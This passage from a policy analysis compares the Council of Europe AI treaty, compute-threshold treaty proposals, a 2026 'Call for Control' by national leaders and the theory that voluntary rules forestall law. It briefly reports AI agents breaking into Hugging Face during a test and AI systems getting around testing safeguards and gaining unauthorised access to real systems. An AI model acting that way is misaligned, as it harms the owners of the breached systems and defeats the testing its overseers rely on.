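The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty on AI on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies made their promises at Seoul. Its committee had worked on the text from June 2022 to March 2024, according to EU Monitor, a website that tracks European legislation. Eleven other states joined the talks, including the United States, Japan and Canada, but not China. The observers were 68 representatives of civil society and industry. Companies could therefore comment, and the drafters took the G7's Hiroshima code into account but did not start from any company's policy.

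The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September binds the states that ratify it. They must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give independent bodies the powers and money to oversee this. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and to complain to an authority. Each state must assess whether to ban uses it considers incompatible with human rights. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of an algorithm would get more help from this treaty than from the Seoul commitments or any company's framework.

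None of the treaty's 36 articles mentions frontier models, computing power, capability thresholds, weapons or the theft of model weights. States must require testing before first use only "where appropriate". The treaty's scope also excludes much of what worries people who work on frontier risks. It doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a lawyer could argue that the treaty covers the break-in because it threatened people's privacy. If the same test had stayed contained, the treaty would not have covered it, however dangerous the model was.

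The treaty is weakest on private companies. A state must apply it in full to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other firms, the state declares whether it will apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe (2024) says in the explanatory report that these can include "administrative and voluntary measures", and elsewhere it lists industry self-regulation agreements among the options. A government could therefore cite the Seoul commitments as its way of meeting a binding treaty. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes how the treaty covers these actors to its origin in the Council of Europe.

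After its adoption, the treaty still needed five ratifications, at least three from member states, and then a wait of at least three months before it could enter into force. The EU signed in 2024, but in 2025 the Commission was still proposing that it ratify. Under that proposal (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*, 2025), the EU would implement the treaty exclusively through its own law, so the treaty would add little for companies already under the AI Act.

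Defenders can reasonably cite this treaty as a case where governments worked without a company's draft and produced nothing on frontier risk. Critics can reply that the committee's job was to write about human rights, and that it started five months before the release of ChatGPT. The drafters also kept the principles general so that states could apply them to technology that changes quickly. The treaty is therefore poor evidence of what a team of safety specialists would have written for a government in 2024. It is better evidence about political will, because the negotiators left each state to decide whether the treaty covers private companies, even though that decision requires no knowledge of biology tests.

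### Treaties that researchers had drafted

Governments could also have used proposals from outside the companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. A regulator can apply that rule without knowing how to test for dangerous abilities. Computing power is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain, so officials can detect and count it.

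The researchers disagreed about where to set the limit. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10^21 operations, to be reviewed at least once a year at a meeting in Geneva. Tolga Bilge proposed 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. Some wanted a second limit, above which only an international laboratory could build models. Bilge added a third, at 2.5 × 10^25, above which nobody could build them. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and management above a computing threshold, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

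Governments used the general idea in their own rules, such as the EU's computing threshold and President Biden's October 2023 order, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No government adopted any of the treaties, which is understandable given how low their limits went. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, some 300 times the lowest proposed limit.

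The proposals also needed company practice. In many of them, a model that crosses the limit must pass evaluations before its developer can continue, but Scholefield and colleagues describe the science of evaluation as immature. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. An international regulator would have known which models to inspect but would still have needed the developers' help to inspect them.

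### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, a group of national leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first list of signatories, headed by the leaders of Norway and Finland, covers 20 countries and the European Commission, and includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

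The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional bodies should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
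3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The call for mandatory testing is less firm than it sounds, because the leaders addressed it to companies and did not promise laws that would make testing compulsory. Frontier developers already require tests of themselves. The statement sets no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. It also uses the term "capability thresholds", which company frameworks had made familiar, so the leaders were relying on the shared vocabulary even in a text that no company signed. They went beyond the companies in proposing an international institution, although Amodei asked the Security Council for something similar two days later.

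| | Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Call for Control, 2026 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds states that ratify it | None | None |
| Testing before release | "Where appropriate" | "Mandatory", with independent evaluators | Each company tests against its own thresholds |
| Capability thresholds | None | Mentioned but not defined | Each company sets its own |
| Protection of model weights | None | None | Companies promise to invest in it |
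| Grounds for stopping | Each state assesses whether to ban harmful uses | None | Company stops if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds |
| Leading American developers | Only if the United States ratifies and chooses to cover them | Did not sign | Signed |

The two texts that governments wrote without company drafts have less technical detail than the Seoul commitments and less influence over the leading firms. The Call's signatories could influence those firms mainly through the Commission, whose powers come from the AI Act, not the Call.

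Of the six states on the first list of Paris Call signatories, all but France had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier, without the companies. The two texts are the closest available comparison of the same governments writing with the companies and without them. In September the governments asked for mandatory testing, with sufficient access for outside evaluators. In November, alongside the companies, they accepted the Paris Call's heavily qualified clause on outside evaluation. In return they got the companies' signatures and a promise of shutdown mechanisms, which the Call for Control lacks. The Paris Call also has a stricter sentence on accountability, but its clause on testing is weaker.

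### The theory that voluntary rules forestall law

Defenders usually assume that a voluntary text takes nothing away, so that even a weak one is a gain. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett questioned that assumption in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms regulate themselves in order to stop a law from being worth fighting for:

1. Citizens who want a law have to pay for it in time and money, because they must organise, follow the details and lobby.
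2. They will do so only if the law would improve on the firms' current behaviour by more than the fight would cost.
3. The firms move first and improve just enough to make the fight not worthwhile.
4. The citizens stay at home, and the firms do less than a law would have required.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 4. Firms can prevent the campaign with voluntary improvements worth slightly more than 6. If the campaign would cost only 1, they have to offer more than 9. The quality of voluntary rules therefore depends on how credible the threat of a law is. The economists concluded that under some conditions such rules leave both sides better off, because nobody has to pay for the political fight.

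They tested the theory on American factories' reports of toxic releases between 1988 and 1992. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, particularly where pollution was initially high. This is good evidence that firms clean up when a law seems more likely, but it does not show that the cleanup prevented a law.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz came closer to testing that in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). In their experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, even modest voluntary programmes by companies reduced all three groups' support for strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. No AI text has come close to full participation, since several leading developers stayed out of the Paris Call and no Chinese developer signed it.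 But the experiments measured what people wanted, and legislators can fail to act for many other reasons.

Some historical cases fit the theory. In the early 1990s US senators threatened to regulate violent video games. The industry set up its own age ratings in 1994, the senators dropped their bill, and Congress never passed a rating law. Online privacy is closer to AI. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission advised Congress against a general privacy law because companies were improving on their own. Commission surveys found that the share of commercial websites with any privacy notice rose from 14% in 1998 to 88% in 2000, but only about 20% of the sites that collected personal details at least partly met all four of its basic standards. The Commission then asked for a law, but Congress had still not passed a general one 25 years later. Congress might not have acted in 1999 anyway, but the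 companies benefited from the delay.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly, and both mismatches make voluntary rules worse for the public. The first is that improvements last. A factory that has bought cleaner equipment will probably keep using it after the campaign against it ends, but an AI company can rewrite a safety policy in an afternoon. The second is that citizens can see how much firms have improved. Outsiders seldom can in AI, so the public could accept an improvement that never happened.

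The AI record contains one clear attempt to use voluntary rules in place of law. In November 2023, about three weeks after the G7 adopted the Hiroshima code, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the AI Act leave the most capable general-purpose models to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The European Parliament refused, and in December the negotiators agreed on binding duties. American state legislators cited the companies' voluntary frameworks as a reason to pass laws, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Members of Congress still introduced stricter bills within about two months of the White House accord of September 2026.

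Company practice could also have weakened the laws without preventing them. The governors of California and New York both rejected a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and a governor can more easily reject such a ban by pointing to a working voluntary system. Nobody has shown that the companies' practice decided either case, and both governors had other reasons to avoid a fight with the industry.

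### The dispute in one inequality

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a good binding rule is worth 1, no rule is worth 0, and a voluntary text on its own is worth *F*. The chance that a binding rule follows is *p* if governments adopt the text and *q* if they do not.

With the text, the public gets the binding rule with probability *p* and otherwise keeps the voluntary text. Without it, the public gets the binding rule with probability *q* and otherwise nothing. The text is therefore the better choice if

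*p* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *q*

Suppose *F* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.3. The two sides are equal when *p* is 0.125, so adopting the text could cut the chance of a law from 30% to 13% and still be slightly better for the public. If *q* is 0.6, the break-even point is 0.5, so adopting the text is a mistake if it cuts the chance of a law from 60% to below 50%. If *q* is below *F*, adopting the text is better for the public even if it rules out a law for good.

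The later law may also have the text's gaps, such as letting each company choose its own thresholds. If that makes the law worth only 0.6, the left side becomes 0.6*p* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and the break-even point for *q* = 0.3 doubles to 0.25. If *q* is 0.6, the text breaks even only when a law is certain to follow.

*F* could also be negative. A hospital might skip its own checks because a developer has signed an international commitment, or a regulator might move its few inspectors elsewhere. If the developer is no more careful than before, the text has made people less safe. The danger is greatest when a signature looks like a certificate, which is why the British institute's warning about evaluations matters.

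| Worth of the voluntary text (*F*) | Worth of a law that follows it | Chance of a law without the text (*q*) | Chance of a law with the text at which they break even (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.42 |

Defenders can adjust the calculation too, because it assumes that a law written without the companies' practice would be good, which conflicts with the knowledge argument. If such a law were worth only 0.5, because its drafters required the wrong tests, a 60% chance of it would be worth 0.3. The break-even point would then fall back to 0.125, provided the law that followed the text was worth the full 1. The Council of Europe's treaty, which is binding but contributes almost nothing on frontier risks, makes this adjustment plausible. The calculation also ignores time. A law in 2030 is worth less than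 the same law in 2027 if models become much more dangerous in between, which matters to critics who think voluntary texts cause delay.

### Which numbers the record supports

The best evidence concerns *F*. The Seoul deadline prompted more companies to publish frameworks, and OpenAI's own threshold contributed to its pause on Astra, but companies did not keep other promises once they became inconvenient. The evidence seems to best support a small positive value, though researchers have mostly measured what companies wrote, not how much harm they prevented. A negative value is possible, but there is little direct evidence for it because nobody has measured false assurance.

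The three state laws let the companies set the thresholds, which supports valuing a later law at less than 1. But the bills that members of Congress introduced in late 2026 would give those decisions to the government, so a law that follows a voluntary text need not have the same gaps.

It is much harder to estimate *p* and *q*. Laws did follow the voluntary texts in three American states, but three related cases from one country are a poor basis for a probability. Nobody has observed both *p* and *q* for the same place and time, because a government either adopted a text or did not. The evidence on *q* is therefore indirect. The AI Act and California's first bill on frontier models both predate the Seoul commitments, so *q* was evidently well above zero in both places. Critics who say that a good law was available are thinking of places like these.

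At the international level, *q* was close to zero in 2023. The main result of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, was a declaration on safe and responsible development. Courthouse News reports that 28 countries signed it, including China and the United States, but it had no technical requirements, and governments had few people who could have written any. Almost any text with some content therefore passes the test, and the defenders' claim that the alternative was nothing is largely right.

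The chance of binding rules then fell further, at least for a time. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" and the United States refused to sign the declaration, according to the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* describes a wider turn that year towards innovation and competition. The EU was considering delaying enforcement of parts of the AI Act, and Washington repealed a rule on exports of AI chips. Governments were already abandoning such laws, so a voluntary text could hardly have prevented them.

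By late 2026 the position had changed. In July the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first dialogue on AI governance, with a report from its new scientific panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the European Commission's president called on 16 September for slowing the pace of frontier models. The Call for Control appeared five days later. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier safety its priority when it leads Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Australia had promised a law, and Congress had three serious bills before it. Companies that had earlier asked for patience were now calling for regulation.

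If these developments raised *q* from about 0.3 to 0.6, a voluntary text of the same quality would be justified only if it did far less damage to the prospects for a law. This affects national texts most. The White House accord has to be compared with bills that Congress could pass, and a reader who thinks those bills have a good chance should hold the accord to a much higher standard than the 2023 commitments. For an agreement that binds both the United States and China, *q* is still very low. Neither country signed the Call for Control, and President Trump rejects global regulation of AI. The Paris Call is therefore much easier to justify as an international text than it would be if a government used it as a reason not to legislate at home.

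Britain may soon provide a test of that last possibility. In 2024 its government promised a law on the most powerful models, and Stanciuc reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, now wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. If he gets a voluntary agreement and the promised law never comes, that would support the theory of forestalled law, while a bill based on the agreement would support the ratchet.
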